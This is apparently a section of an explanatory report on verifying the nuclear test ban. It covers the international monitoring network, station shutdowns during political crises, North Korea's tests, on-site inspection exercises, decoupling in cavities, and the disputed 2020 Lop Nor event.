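Analysts then check the last automatic list against the waveforms. At the prototype centre in 2000, they rejected about half of the events the computer had listed, and about a tenth of the events in the finished bulletin were ones it had missed. The prototype's bulletins contained 99,212 events in just over five years, or about 53 a day. The bulletins from Vienna now contain roughly 100 a day.

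The bulletin and the underlying records go to the national data centres, where each government's own experts can repeat the analysis. The public has less access than it did during the trial. Anyone could use the prototype centre's website from January 1995, but in April 2000 the centre put its newer results on a secure server. Scientists can now apply to the CTBTO for data to use in research.

### Who can switch a station off?

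The state that hosts or takes responsibility for a station owns and operates it. Governments often have a scientific institution run the station. The University of Alaska Fairbanks, for example, runs 22 IMS stations for the United States. The CTBTO sets the technical standards. It also pays most of the running costs, except at auxiliary seismic stations, where the host state does.

A host country can cut a station's power or data link, and the CTBTO in Vienna can't prevent it. But everyone who receives the data can see the gap. Stations have to be online at least 98 per cent of the time, which allows about seven days of outages a year. An hour-long gap could therefore be an ordinary fault, although some hosts have stopped sending data at suspicious moments.

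Sending false data would be harder. A signature shows only that nobody changed the data after the device signed them, so a host could try to disturb the seismometer or feed a false voltage into the digitiser. Sensors on the equipment can detect if someone opens it, and test pulses show whether an instrument is responding normally. Large earthquakes provide another check because they shake the whole network, so a station with a missing, late or upside-down signal would soon stand out. Comparing stations in this way would expose the swapped wires that Western experts feared in 1958.

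To hide a test by tampering with its stations' data, the host country would have to remove the explosion's waves within minutes, while leaving the background noise and any distant earthquakes intact. Stations in other countries would still record any sizeable explosion, so tampering would be most useful for a test so small that only the host's own stations could detect it.

### Who decides that a test took place?

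The CTBTO's data centre locates events, measures them and screens out those that look natural, but the treaty leaves the final judgment on whether an event was a nuclear test to the member states. They can also use their own intelligence. *Seismology and CTBT Verification* distinguishes monitoring under the treaty from monitoring by governments, through national technical means, and by private and national research organisations. Any member state may use objective information from its national technical means to support a request for an inspection.

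The organisation has good reasons to let governments judge whether an event was a nuclear test. If it made that judgement itself, it would be accusing one of its own members, which might own several of the stations that produced the evidence. The accused state could also block any verdict that required consensus. Governments also have satellite images and intercepted messages that they will not share with an international staff, and they differ on how much evidence justifies an accusation.

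The disadvantage is that no official body can settle a dispute. A formal finding from an international body might have ended the argument over the 1997 Kara Sea earthquake sooner. Small states have the same right to the data as the United States or Russia, but few have enough seismologists to make full use of it, so many probably rely on a larger ally or on university scientists.

On balance, this arrangement seems sensible, because the data are harder to dismiss when the people who collect them have no power to rule that a country has conducted a nuclear test. But it works only if enough governments and independent experts can analyse the data themselves.

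### Six tests in North Korea

North Korea's nuclear tests were the first real trials of the system, which was still under construction. The magnitudes below come from the Vienna centre, and the yields are typical outside estimates.

| Date | mb | Estimated yield | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | Under 1 kt | Detected in northern Canada about two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 2 to 5 kt | None detected |
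| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 6 to 16 kt | Detected in Japan after 55 days |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 6 to 15 kt | Detected in Japan after seven weeks; possibly from the test |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 10 to 25 kt | None detected |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | Mostly 140 to 250 kt | No conclusive IMS detection; South Korea reported traces |

The system detected and located all six. The first was the hardest because it was so small. *Garwin & Von Hippel on NORK Nuke Test* (Kerr, 2006) quotes two independent estimates of its yield. Terry Wallace, who had estimated the yields of the 1998 tests, put it at 0.5 to 2 kt, with 90 per cent confidence that it was below 1 kt. Lynn Sykes put it at 0.4 kt, with 95 per cent confidence that it was below 1 kt.

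Yields were less certain than locations because no outsider has calibrated the site. For the 2017 test, which had a magnitude of 6.1, the Semipalatinsk and Nevada formulas give yields that differ by a factor of about three.

Xenon was harder still to find. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about 5.2 days, so after the 55 days that passed in 2013 the fraction left was

(1/2)^(55/5.2) ≈ 1/1,500

Xenon-131m decays more slowly, with a half-life of about 12 days, and about 4% of it remained. The ratio between the two isotopes helped analysts date the gas to around the time of the test. Medical isotope factories and nuclear reactors also release xenon, so a faint trace like the one in early 2016 is weak evidence by itself. Analysts could link xenon with much confidence only to the tests of 2006 and 2013.

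This is a strong record for detection, but North Korea was not trying to hide its tests. It announced every one and conducted them all at the same site, so after the first test in 2006, seismologists could compare new explosions with earlier ones.

The seismic events that followed the 2017 test were a better trial of how well seismologists can tell explosions from other events. About eight and a half minutes after the explosion, stations recorded a smaller event, most likely rock collapsing at the site. On 23 September a small earthquake struck a few kilometres away. China's earthquake agency first called it a suspected explosion, then decided that it was natural. It was too close to the test tunnels for its location to rule out an explosion, but its strong S waves pointed to an earthquake. More small earthquakes followed over the next few years in an area where seismologists had recorded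 very few before, probably because the 2017 explosion had disturbed nearby faults.

### On-site inspection

Inspectors could look for the proof that seismic waves cannot provide. The CTBTO (2025) says that "the final confirmation must still come from what is found on the ground". Under the treaty, any member state may request an inspection, based on IMS data, its own national technical means or both. The Executive Council, which has 51 member states, must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour. The CTBT therefore provides neither the automatic inspections that Western governments wanted in 1958 nor the veto that the Soviet Union wanted.

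The inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. Speed matters because aftershocks die away and xenon decays. They can set up seismometers, fly over the area, measure radiation and sample gas from the soil, and with further approval they can drill. The inspected state may restrict access to sensitive places unrelated to the suspected test.

The inspection area may not exceed 1,000 square kilometres, which is also the treaty's goal for the area of uncertainty around an event's estimated location. If the uncertainty ellipse is larger, the inspectors may search the wrong place.

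None of this will be available until the treaty enters into force, because there is not yet an Executive Council to approve a request, and no state has a legal duty to admit inspectors. For now the CTBTO can only run practice exercises. Its third large field exercise, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026 in Namibia's Erongo region. About 250 experts took part, with some 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Summers and Bramnik's *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)* describes plans for a support centre in Vienna to assist the team in the field.

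The organisers of the exercise in Namibia hid evidence for the inspectors to find, but used no nuclear material. Hartman (2026) reports in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* that the search area covered about 900 square kilometres and the exercise cost N$150 million. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that one group played the inspectors, another the inspected state and a third the states that had requested the inspection. Experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part. The exercise could test equipment and procedures, but Namibia had invited the inspectors, and a government that had just carried out a secret test would be a much less willing host.

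## What happened to monitoring when relations broke down?

Namibia's government wanted the inspectors to come, but monitoring matters most when a government would rather not be watched. That happened several times after 1958, and three kinds of instrument fared differently. A state's own instruments, such as AFTAC's, stood on home or allied soil and needed nothing from the country they observed. Open scientific stations, such as those of the WWSSN, ran wherever an institution wanted to host one. Treaty stations on the observed state's territory depended on that state for power, staff and a data link.

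| Crisis | What went on | What stopped | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1961 | American detection network; first open stations | Test moratorium, then the Geneva talks | Soviet Union ended the moratorium |
| Cuba, 1962 | Both sides' own monitoring; contacts on inspections | Nothing lasting | |
| 1979–85 | Both sides' own monitoring; experts' data exchange | Three-power talks on a complete ban | United States declined to resume them |
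| China, 2018–19 | Stations in neighbouring countries | Data from Chinese treaty stations | China, by the American account |
| Nyonoksa, 2019 | Seismic and infrasound detection | Data from at least four Russian radionuclide stations | Probably Russia |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Treaty array at Malin | No known long shutdown | |
| 2025–26 | Treaty network | Part of the American contribution | United States |

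### Berlin and Cuba

At the end of August 1961, less than three weeks after the Berlin Wall went up, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, ending a moratorium both superpowers had kept since late 1958. The first explosion came on 1 September, and the White House announced it the same day. More than fifty others followed by early November, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons.

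The United States kept detecting tests throughout, but only partly with seismographs. Nearly all of these explosions took place in the air, so much of the detection relied on microphones and air-sampling aircraft. The Soviet Union conducted its first underground test on 11 October, in the middle of the series.

The Geneva test-ban conference adjourned within days of the first explosion and ended in January 1962, so the control posts the experts had designed in 1958 were never built. The open network grew in the meantime, and the WWSSN's first station began operating in October 1961, the month of the 50-megaton explosion.

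The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 interrupted even less. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing nuclear weapons during it, including some high above the atmosphere. The following winter, their positions on inspections were closer than before.

These two crises are weak evidence that monitoring survives hostility. The United States had no instruments on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union had none in Nevada, so neither government had any foreign instruments to switch off. The crises do show that a state's own instruments keep working through a confrontation, but hardly anyone doubted that.

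### Talks lapse, experts carry on

The years after 1979 are a better test, because by then the two governments had plans for cooperative monitoring that they could lose. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a complete test ban since 1977, and the plans included seismic stations inside each country. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 largely stalled the talks. The delegations last met in November 1980, and in 1982 the Reagan administration decided not to resume negotiations, and the stations were never built.

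The Group of Scientific Experts in Geneva kept meeting. Its first worldwide trial ran in the autumn of 1984, with data centres in Moscow and Washington. Relations between the two countries were about as bad as at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983 and walked out of the talks on missiles in Europe two months later.

The experts' exchange required little of governments, which probably helped it survive. They sent measurements instead of full records, so they could leave out whatever they preferred not to report. Letting foreigners directly read the records of instruments on Soviet soil was a far larger concession, which the Soviet Union did not make until Gorbachev led it.

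The open stations of the WWSSN suffered in these years too, but from a lack of American money and not from hostile governments.

### Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at the Nyonoksa missile range, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five specialists from the state nuclear company, Rosatom. American officials later said that it came from a nuclear reaction during the recovery of a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea. The treaty network's seismic and infrasound stations recorded the explosion, although it was not a nuclear test.

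Two days later the Russian radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data to Vienna. On 13 August the stations at Bilibino, in the far east, and Zalesovo, in southern Siberia, also stopped. The station operators reported communication and network problems. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that the accident was no business of the CTBTO and that Russia supplied such data voluntarily.

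Ryabkov had a point on both counts, since the treaty deals with nuclear explosions and is not in force. The technical explanation is harder to believe. A fault in a shared link could cut off data from several stations at once, but these four failed in two pairs, three days apart, and all were of the type that could have detected debris from the accident.

The timing also fits how these stations work. Dubna and Kirov are both nearly 900 km from Nyonoksa, so a wind of 10 metres per second blowing towards them would have carried any debris there in about a day, arriving on about 9 August. A radionuclide station draws air through a filter for a day, waits a day for natural radioactivity to fade and then measures the filter for another day. The result from a filter exposed on 9 August would have come on the 11th or 12th, after the data had stopped.

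If Russian officials meant to hide the cause of the accident, they failed. Russia's own weather service reported that air samples from nearby Severodvinsk contained short-lived isotopes of strontium, barium and lanthanum, which outside experts took as evidence of a reactor. By 20 August Bilibino was working again and sending the missing data. The episode still set a poor precedent, because a state apparently cut off treaty data over an embarrassing accident and faced almost no consequences.

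### China's stations

American officials had a similar complaint about China. According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, the State Department's 2020 report on arms control compliance said China had a practice of blocking the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors there. The unclassified text gave little detail and referred authorised readers to secret reports.

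A CTBTO spokeswoman said that April that data from China's five certified stations had flowed without a break since the end of August 2019, after an interruption that began in 2018. Her statement confirms the gap but doesn't establish the motive. The timing looks suspicious because, according to SWP, the State Department voiced concern in August 2019 that China had carried out several nuclear tests in 2018. However, a government can also withhold data while it negotiates the terms of a station's operation, and the treaty did not yet oblige China to send any.

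The interruption of 2018 and 2019 had also ended before the disputed event near Lop Nor in June 2020, so it does not explain why that case is hard to settle.

China has since become more involved in the network. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that a Chinese infrasound station was certified in 2025 and that two Chinese radionuclide stations had maintenance visits. The radionuclide station at Lanzhou matters more than most because winds over western China blow mainly from the west, so radioactive gas leaking from the Lop Nor test site would tend to drift further into China. Lanzhou is well over 1,000 km south-east of the site.

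### A treaty station in a war

Ukraine hosts one treaty station, a seismic array at Malin, about 100 km north-west of Kyiv. The array kept recording even when Russian troops advancing on the capital came within tens of kilometres of it in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion. Seismologists at NORSAR and in Ukraine used its data to identify more than 1,200 explosions in the provinces around Kyiv between February and November 2022.

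That was impressive, but it is weak evidence of how monitoring would fare in a hostile host country. Ukraine was under attack and had strong reason to keep the instruments on. The dangers to Malin came from shelling and power cuts, which can shut down a station regardless of what its owner wants.

Russia's behaviour is better evidence of whether treaty stations keep operating when relations turn hostile. While it was at war with Ukraine, which the United States and most of Europe were arming, Russia kept sending data to an organisation funded largely by those countries.

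The war also showed that seismic arrays in neighbouring countries can detect small events. Around the time the Kakhovka dam collapsed in June 2023, an array in Romania, about 620 km away, picked up signals of an explosion at the dam, with a magnitude between 1 and 2.

### What one silent station costs

A common reply to worries about missing stations, illustrated by the Romanian record, is that seismic waves cross borders, so a host that turns off its own instruments can't stop stations elsewhere from recording a test. When Pakistan's Nilore station stopped sending data before the test of 28 May 1998, 65 others still recorded the explosions. A government that cuts off its data on the day of a test gains almost nothing, and the gap attracts attention.

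For a test of a kiloton or more, that reply is right. For small explosions it is not, and the Norwegian study of India's announced tests of 13 May 1998 allows a rough estimate of the difference. With Nilore, the largest explosion that could have escaped notice had a magnitude of 2.4. With only distant stations it was 2.9. A slope of 0.75 between magnitude and the logarithm of yield turns that difference into a ratio of yields:

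10^((2.9 − 2.4) / 0.75) ≈ 4.6

Losing one good nearby station would have let a tester hide an explosion four to five times as large. The figure would differ at other sites. Losing a nearby station weakens monitoring most when the test site is deep inside a large country, because every foreign station is then far away.

Telling an explosion from an earthquake also becomes harder, because a distant station may record only a weak P wave. Losing the stations on one side of an event stretches the uncertainty ellipse around its estimated location, so inspectors could search the wrong valley.

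A missing radionuclide station is the hardest kind for neighbouring countries to make up for. Radioactive gas travels in a plume, so a station 500 km upwind of a leak records nothing, and the plume may be too thin to measure by the time it crosses a border. The Washington Times (2007) reported that American officials saw CTBTO stations as the only way to monitor possible testing in closed countries such as Iran and China, "except for seismic activity". The officials were arguing for funding, but they were right to make an exception for seismic activity.

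Delay also does damage. If a station keeps sampling and only its data link is down, the host can send the results later, as Bilibino's operators did. If the sampler itself has stopped, nobody can sample the air that has already passed. Outsiders cannot tell which has happened. Even a stored filter loses some of its value as its isotopes decay. After a week, about two-thirds of the barium-140 from a nuclear reaction remains, but the strontium-91, which has a half-life of less than ten hours, is almost all gone. Short-lived isotopes like these are the best guide to when the reaction took place.

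### Russia revokes its ratification

President Putin signed the law withdrawing Russia's ratification of the CTBT in November 2023. According to SWP, Russia wanted to be on an equal footing with the United States, which has never ratified the treaty. Russia remained a signatory, and its officials said the treaty's monitoring stations in Russia would keep working.

Russia's withdrawal of its ratification did not release it from any duty to run the stations, because the treaty was not in force and ratifying it had never created one. Russian cooperation was voluntary before 2023, as Ryabkov had pointed out in 2019, and it still is. Other host countries are in much the same position. The network has facilities in 89 countries, and by the end of 2025 only 42 of them had an agreement in force with the CTBTO on matters such as maintenance, tax and customs.

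Kommersant reported in September 2026 that the Russian authorities still blame the United States for the treaty's failure to enter into force.

### "On an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis", citing Russian and Chinese tests. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon backed away from the announcement. Russia also threatened to resume testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026), while both Russia and China denied having tested.

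A 1990s presidential directive cited by SWP allows six to ten months to prepare a simple test with few instruments and two to three years for a fully instrumented one. The shorter period has passed. In October 2026 Daryl Kimball, director of a Washington group that supports the treaty, still spoke of American testing as a threat and said that no state was openly violating the ban (Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026)).

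The dispute is now about the treaty itself. That same month, the American mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, argued at a public event in New York that the monitoring system could not verify a ban on explosions of any size. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that several diplomats found his presentation "confrontational".

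Yeaw is right that no network can detect explosions down to zero yield, but that is a reason to make monitoring more sensitive, as the United States has also argued. In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France proposed that the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty discuss ways to detect tests of any yield. Officials from all five met in New York in October and said nothing in public about the results. CNN reported that the Americans had discussed reciprocal visits to test sites with China, and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making the proposal. Earlier, the Biden administration had invited the other four governments to send observers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined.

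No government has yet run treaty stations on its own soil while openly testing nuclear weapons against the wishes of the other members. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed the treaty. If the United States or Russia resumed testing, other countries would record a large explosion whatever the tester did with its own stations. Nobody knows whether the tester would keep sending data about a later, smaller test.

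### The American contribution

The United States has generally paid for the parts of the system that give it data. The Arms Control Association reported from internal documents that the Bush administration decided in 2001 to keep funding the sensor network but not the preparations for on-site inspection. For fiscal year 2006, the administration asked Congress for $14.4 million, about a third less than the $22 million that the CTBTO regarded as the American share. Americans could not work for the organisation until their government paid its arrears.

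The first Trump administration kept CTBTO funding in its budget despite deep cuts to other international bodies. Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Funding Included in State FY 2018 Budget Request* quotes the State Department's reason, that a weaker network could deprive the United States of "an irreplaceable source of nuclear explosion monitoring data". This suggests the network is valuable even to a government with more sensors of its own than any other.

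The recent payment record is worse. By the end of 2025, the United States had paid only part of its contribution for that year, while Russia and China had paid in full (CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025)). By 23 August 2026, Russia and China had paid part of their 2026 contributions and the United States had paid nothing towards its own (CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026)). August is too early to call this a refusal, since 66 of the 188 signatories had paid nothing by then. But the United States is the largest contributor, and it was falling short for the second year running. In February 2026, it had relied on a treaty station in Kazakhstan for its public case against China.

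The shortfall comes on top of a frozen budget. In late 2025 the member states agreed not to raise the budget for 2026 and 2027, even for inflation. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, the same money would buy about 6 per cent less after two years. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that the European Union expressed concern about the freeze at a meeting in Vienna that August, and urged states in arrears to pay "without further delay".

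Much of the equipment is old. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025. The CTBTO has so far saved money by extending the life of major equipment instead of replacing it, but now says it cannot keep doing so. If a detector breaks down and the replacement takes a year to arrive, the gap in the record is the same as if the host country had switched the station off.

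## How small a test can be hidden, and what happened at Lop Nor in 2020?

Even when every station is working, a tester can hide a larger explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. American officials say China did this at its Lop Nor test site on 22 June 2020.

### Why a cavity muffles an explosion

In an ordinary underground test, which seismologists call coupled, the device sits tightly against the rock and spends much of its energy melting and crushing it. In a large enough cavity, most of the energy instead raises the gas pressure (US National Research Council, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 2012). The gas pushes on the cavity wall too weakly to break the rock, which stretches slightly and springs back, sending out much weaker waves than a coupled test does.

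The weight of the rock overhead limits how much pressure the wall can take. Rock is strong when something squeezes it and weak when something pulls it apart. The load above squeezes the rock around the cavity, and the gas inside pushes the other way. A common rule, named after the physicist Albert Latter, keeps the gas pressure p below half the pressure of the overlying rock:

p ≤ ½ρgh

Here ρ is the density of the rock, g is the acceleration of gravity and h is the depth. In salt at a depth of 1 km, the limit is about 100 times atmospheric pressure. Because the gas pressure is proportional to the yield Y divided by the cavity's volume, the volume must grow in proportion to Y/h, and the diameter in proportion to its cube root:

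diameter ∝ (Y / h)^(1/3)

The National Research Council gives a cavity diameter of about 73 m for a 5 kt explosion in salt at 900 m. By this rule, a 10 kt explosion at the same depth would need about 92 m, and so would a 5 kt explosion at half the depth. A 300-ton explosion at 900 m would need only about 29 m.

Once a cavity is large enough for the surrounding rock to stay elastic, making it larger doesn't weaken the seismic signal any further. Even then, the reduction for a 1 kt explosion falls from about 70-fold at low frequencies to 30-fold at 15 cycles per second and 10-fold at 25. Stations at regional distance from Lop Nor can often record waves up to 20 cycles per second.

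### From a factor of 300 to a factor of 70

Latter and three colleagues proposed decoupling in 1959, which means setting off a device in a large cavity to weaken its seismic signal. They compared the calculated signal from a 1.7 kt device in a salt cavity with the measured signal from the Rainier test, which had the same yield but was packed into Nevada tuff, a soft volcanic rock. The calculated signal was about 300 times smaller, according to *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions*. That March the Panel on Seismic Improvement considered several ways of hiding a test and judged this one the most promising, *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* reports.

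American scientists then confirmed the principle in a project called Cowboy by setting off eight chemical charges in two spherical holes in salt. *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, from the RAND Corporation, adds that a hole too small for its charge still muffled the signal, and that the effect weakened only gradually as the charge grew. RAND concluded that a tester could probably hide a 20 kt explosion from the proposed Geneva network in a cavity no bigger than some that already existed.

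The factor of 300 reflected both the cavity and the type of rock, because the cavity was in salt and the comparison shot was in tuff. The Salmon and Sterling tests separated the two effects, because both explosions were in the same salt and their waves followed the same paths. Salmon, a coupled explosion in 1964, left a cavity about 17 m in radius, and two years later testers fired the 0.38 kt Sterling device inside it. After seismologists adjusted for yield, Sterling's waves were about 72 (±8) times weaker than those of a coupled explosion. A calculation made just before the test had predicted a factor of 125.

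Sterling is still the only nuclear test known to have been almost fully decoupled. In 1976 the Soviet Union tried a larger one at Azgir, in Kazakhstan, firing 8 to 10 kt in a 74 m cavity left by an earlier explosion. By the cube-root rule, that cavity was large enough for only about 6 kt. Distant stations found the waves only 12 to 15 times weaker than a coupled explosion would have produced. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the event, which had a magnitude of 4.06. Two later computer models, both adjusted to fit Sterling, gave a factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir. The gradual weakening RAND described therefore did not hold for a real nuclear explosion in salt, and a tester who slightly overfills a cavity can lose most of the benefit of decoupling.

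### Obstacles for a cheat

The National Research Council's seismologists considered it "not credible" that the countries of most concern to the United States could hide tests of 1 to 10 kt by reducing the seismic signal by a factor of 50 to 100. Their first reason was the shortage of data. A tester who had only the Sterling test and some unreliable models as a guide would have to dig a much larger cavity than the calculations required, or abandon the plan.

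Geology also makes decoupling harder. Large deep cavities are easiest to make in salt, but Lop Nor and Novaya Zemlya have no thick salt deposits, and none are known in North Korea. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that, according to the same study, a cavity in hard rock reduces the seismic signal less, by about 20 to 40 times. Old explosions have left cavities in salt, but the cavity from a 1 kt explosion is only big enough to decouple about 70 tons. Other countries know where all the larger cavities are, and those places have so few earthquakes that any seismic event there would look suspicious.

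Digging the cavity or releasing radioactive gas could also reveal a test. A spherical cavity 73 m across holds about 200,000 cubic metres, so a tester would have to remove roughly 450,000 tonnes of salt without being seen in satellite images. In 1985 the United States fired a small device called Mill Yard in a cavity in Nevada, and ventilating the tunnel afterwards released 5.9 curies of radioactivity. A state developing a new weapon would probably need several tests and would run these risks each time.

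Most of these difficulties are smaller at lower yields. A 300-ton explosion at a depth of 900 m would need a cavity of about 12,000 cubic metres, which means digging out roughly 33,000 tonnes of granite. At a third of that depth, the tester would have to dig out three times as much. That is still a normal mining job, especially at a test site where crews are already digging tunnels. An earlier National Academies study, from 2002, put the largest explosion that a state could confidently hide at 1 to 2 kt, well above the yield of the alleged Chinese test.

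### The accusation and the replies

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026 that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them. He also said that China was preparing tests with planned yields in the hundreds of tons.

The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the date of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis had found no sign of an explosion in public seismic data either.

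On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state who later called the ban unverifiable, gave details at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. A station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from the test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 GMT. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). He gave no yield and declined to say whether the United States had any evidence beyond the seismic record.

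In a second statement that day, the CTBTO said its network had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. It said both were "far below" the roughly 500 tons at which the network can identify an explosion, so the data alone could not show the cause. The two statements are compatible, but the first gave the impression that the network had detected no signal. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, says the change is unexplained and suggests that American officials and the CTBTO may have been in contact.

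NORSAR, the Norwegian institute, published its own analysis on 19 February. It found that the P waves were strong compared with the S waves, as they would be from an explosion. But small earthquakes can look the same, particularly when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR could not locate the event precisely and wrote that it "cannot confirm or refute" the claim of a nuclear test.

Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. This is weak evidence against a test, because the site is large and a well-contained explosion in a tunnel might leave no mark on the surface. Crews could also have dug the cavity before March.

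China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. The ministry gave no data to support its denial, although China could have published records from its own stations, which are probably closer to the event than any foreign one.

### How large would the explosion have been?

The Semipalatinsk formula gives about 5 tons for a magnitude of 2.75, and the Nevada formula gives about 36. Seismologists fitted both formulas mainly to much larger explosions. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tons. SWP uses 10 tons and attributes the figure to the State Department, although Yeaw declined to give a figure. All these estimates assume a coupled explosion. The table shows how much a tester could have hidden in a hard-rock cavity.

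| Apparent yield if coupled | True yield if muffled 20 times | True yield if muffled 40 times |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tons | 60 tons | 120 tons |
| 10 tons | 200 tons | 400 tons |
| 15 tons | 300 tons | 600 tons |

The table assumes that wave height grows in proportion to yield, as the National Research Council does in its examples. In the Semipalatinsk formula, wave height grows more slowly than yield. By that formula, a cavity that made the waves 20 to 40 times smaller could make an explosion of about 540 to 1,400 tons look like one of 10 tons. Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's seismology work, gave a similarly wide range, from hundreds of tons to perhaps a kiloton.

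The hard-rock factors are the better guide for Lop Nor, because the National Research Council found no thick salt deposit at depth at the test site. Rodgers and Bermudez write that Lop Nor's salt lake makes it suitable for decoupling, but a salt lake at the surface is not the same as a thick deposit at depth.

None of these calculations is evidence that a test took place. The yield estimate of 200 to 400 tons assumes that the event was a decoupled nuclear explosion, and it is meaningless if the event was an earthquake.

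### Was the second signal a collapsing cavity?

SWP treats the double signal as further evidence of a test. It suggests that the first event was the explosion and the second was the cavity falling in. If so, both events should have come from the same place, but the CTBTO's published locations are 0.43 degrees of latitude and 0.41 degrees of longitude apart:

√(48² + 35²) ≈ 59 km

That distance would rule out a collapse if the locations were accurate, but the CTBTO gave no margin of error, and the error may be large. NORSAR said that only one station had recorded the events, so the locations depend on a single array's estimates of distance and direction. If the station was Makanchi, as SWP says, the two locations are about 865 and 880 km from it and almost 4 degrees apart in direction. An error of a few degrees in direction could account for most of the 59 km, and would not be surprising for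 such weak signals. We therefore can't tell from these locations whether the two events happened in the same place.

Both locations are also at least 100 km farther from Makanchi than the test site is. Distance is calculated from the delay between the P and S waves, and the measured delay would have to be wrong by about ten seconds for the events to have come from the site. An error that large would need an explanation, even though weak S waves are easy to misread.

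The collapse theory is also hard to reconcile with full decoupling, which depends on the cavity wall staying intact. A cavity that fell in after 12 seconds was probably too small for the explosion, and at Azgir a cavity that was too small lost most of its muffling effect. A collapse would therefore suggest that the cavity reduced the signal by less than a factor of 20 to 40, and that the yield was below SWP's 200 to 400 tons. Yeaw spoke of a single explosion and did not mention a collapse. Two small earthquakes in quick succession would also fit the record.

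The public evidence is too weak to justify either government's confidence. The strong P waves make an explosion plausible, but the published locations are evidence against the event having happened at the test site. American officials may know more from intelligence they have not released.

### An imitation in Nevada

On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, set off a chemical explosion in a tunnel at the Nevada test site. NNSA (2026) said the main aim was to get better at detecting decoupled explosions, and cited the alleged Chinese test as an example.

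The shot matches one in *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Myers, Abbott and colleagues, 2024), which describes a plan for three explosions with identical charges in the same tunnel complex. The first, in October 2023, was coupled and had the force of 16.3 tons of TNT, according to *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (SSA, 2024). Stations at least 300 km away recorded it. The second, planned for 2026, was to be fully decoupled in a half-spherical chamber with a radius of 11 m. The third, planned for 2027, uses a smaller chamber that should muffle the signal only partly.

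Because the charge and the surrounding rock are nearly the same each time, scientists can measure the muffling directly by dividing one record by another. The decoupled chamber in Nevada has a volume of about 2,800 cubic metres, or about 170 cubic metres per ton of explosive, more than three times Sterling's 51 or so. If it muffled the explosion by a factor of 30, the shot would have looked like about half a ton. The teams also put tracer gases in the explosive to study how gas escapes through the rock, since escaping gas could reveal a test that seismographs miss.

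NNSA's announcement did not give the size of the charge or any results, and the agency does not seem to have published results since. Even good results would not settle what happened in 2020, because the Nevada tunnel is in volcanic tuff, while China tested in granite and other rock, and the charge was far smaller than the alleged Chinese device.

### The limits of a zero-yield ban

The United States reads the CTBT as banning any test that starts a supercritical chain reaction. Seismographs measure shaking, which at very low yields depends little on whether there was such a reaction. In a permitted "subcritical" experiment, scientists use chemical explosives to compress plutonium without starting one. In a banned "hydronuclear" test, they let the reaction run briefly, with a yield of up to about 100 kg of TNT. The chemical explosives can release as much energy as that, so even a perfect seismic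 record might look the same in both cases.

Natural events would also hide the signal. The Semipalatinsk formula, extrapolated far beyond its range, gives a 100 kg explosion a magnitude of about 1.5. By the usual rule that earthquakes become ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, the Earth has roughly 5,700 a day of at least that size. Testing in a cavity would reduce the explosion's magnitude further.

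The National Research Council concluded that nobody could rule out such tests at the Russian and Chinese sites without access to the sites. The treaty text also does not technically define a nuclear explosion. American officials say the negotiators shared the zero-yield understanding, but it is disputed whether Russia considers hydronuclear tests legal.

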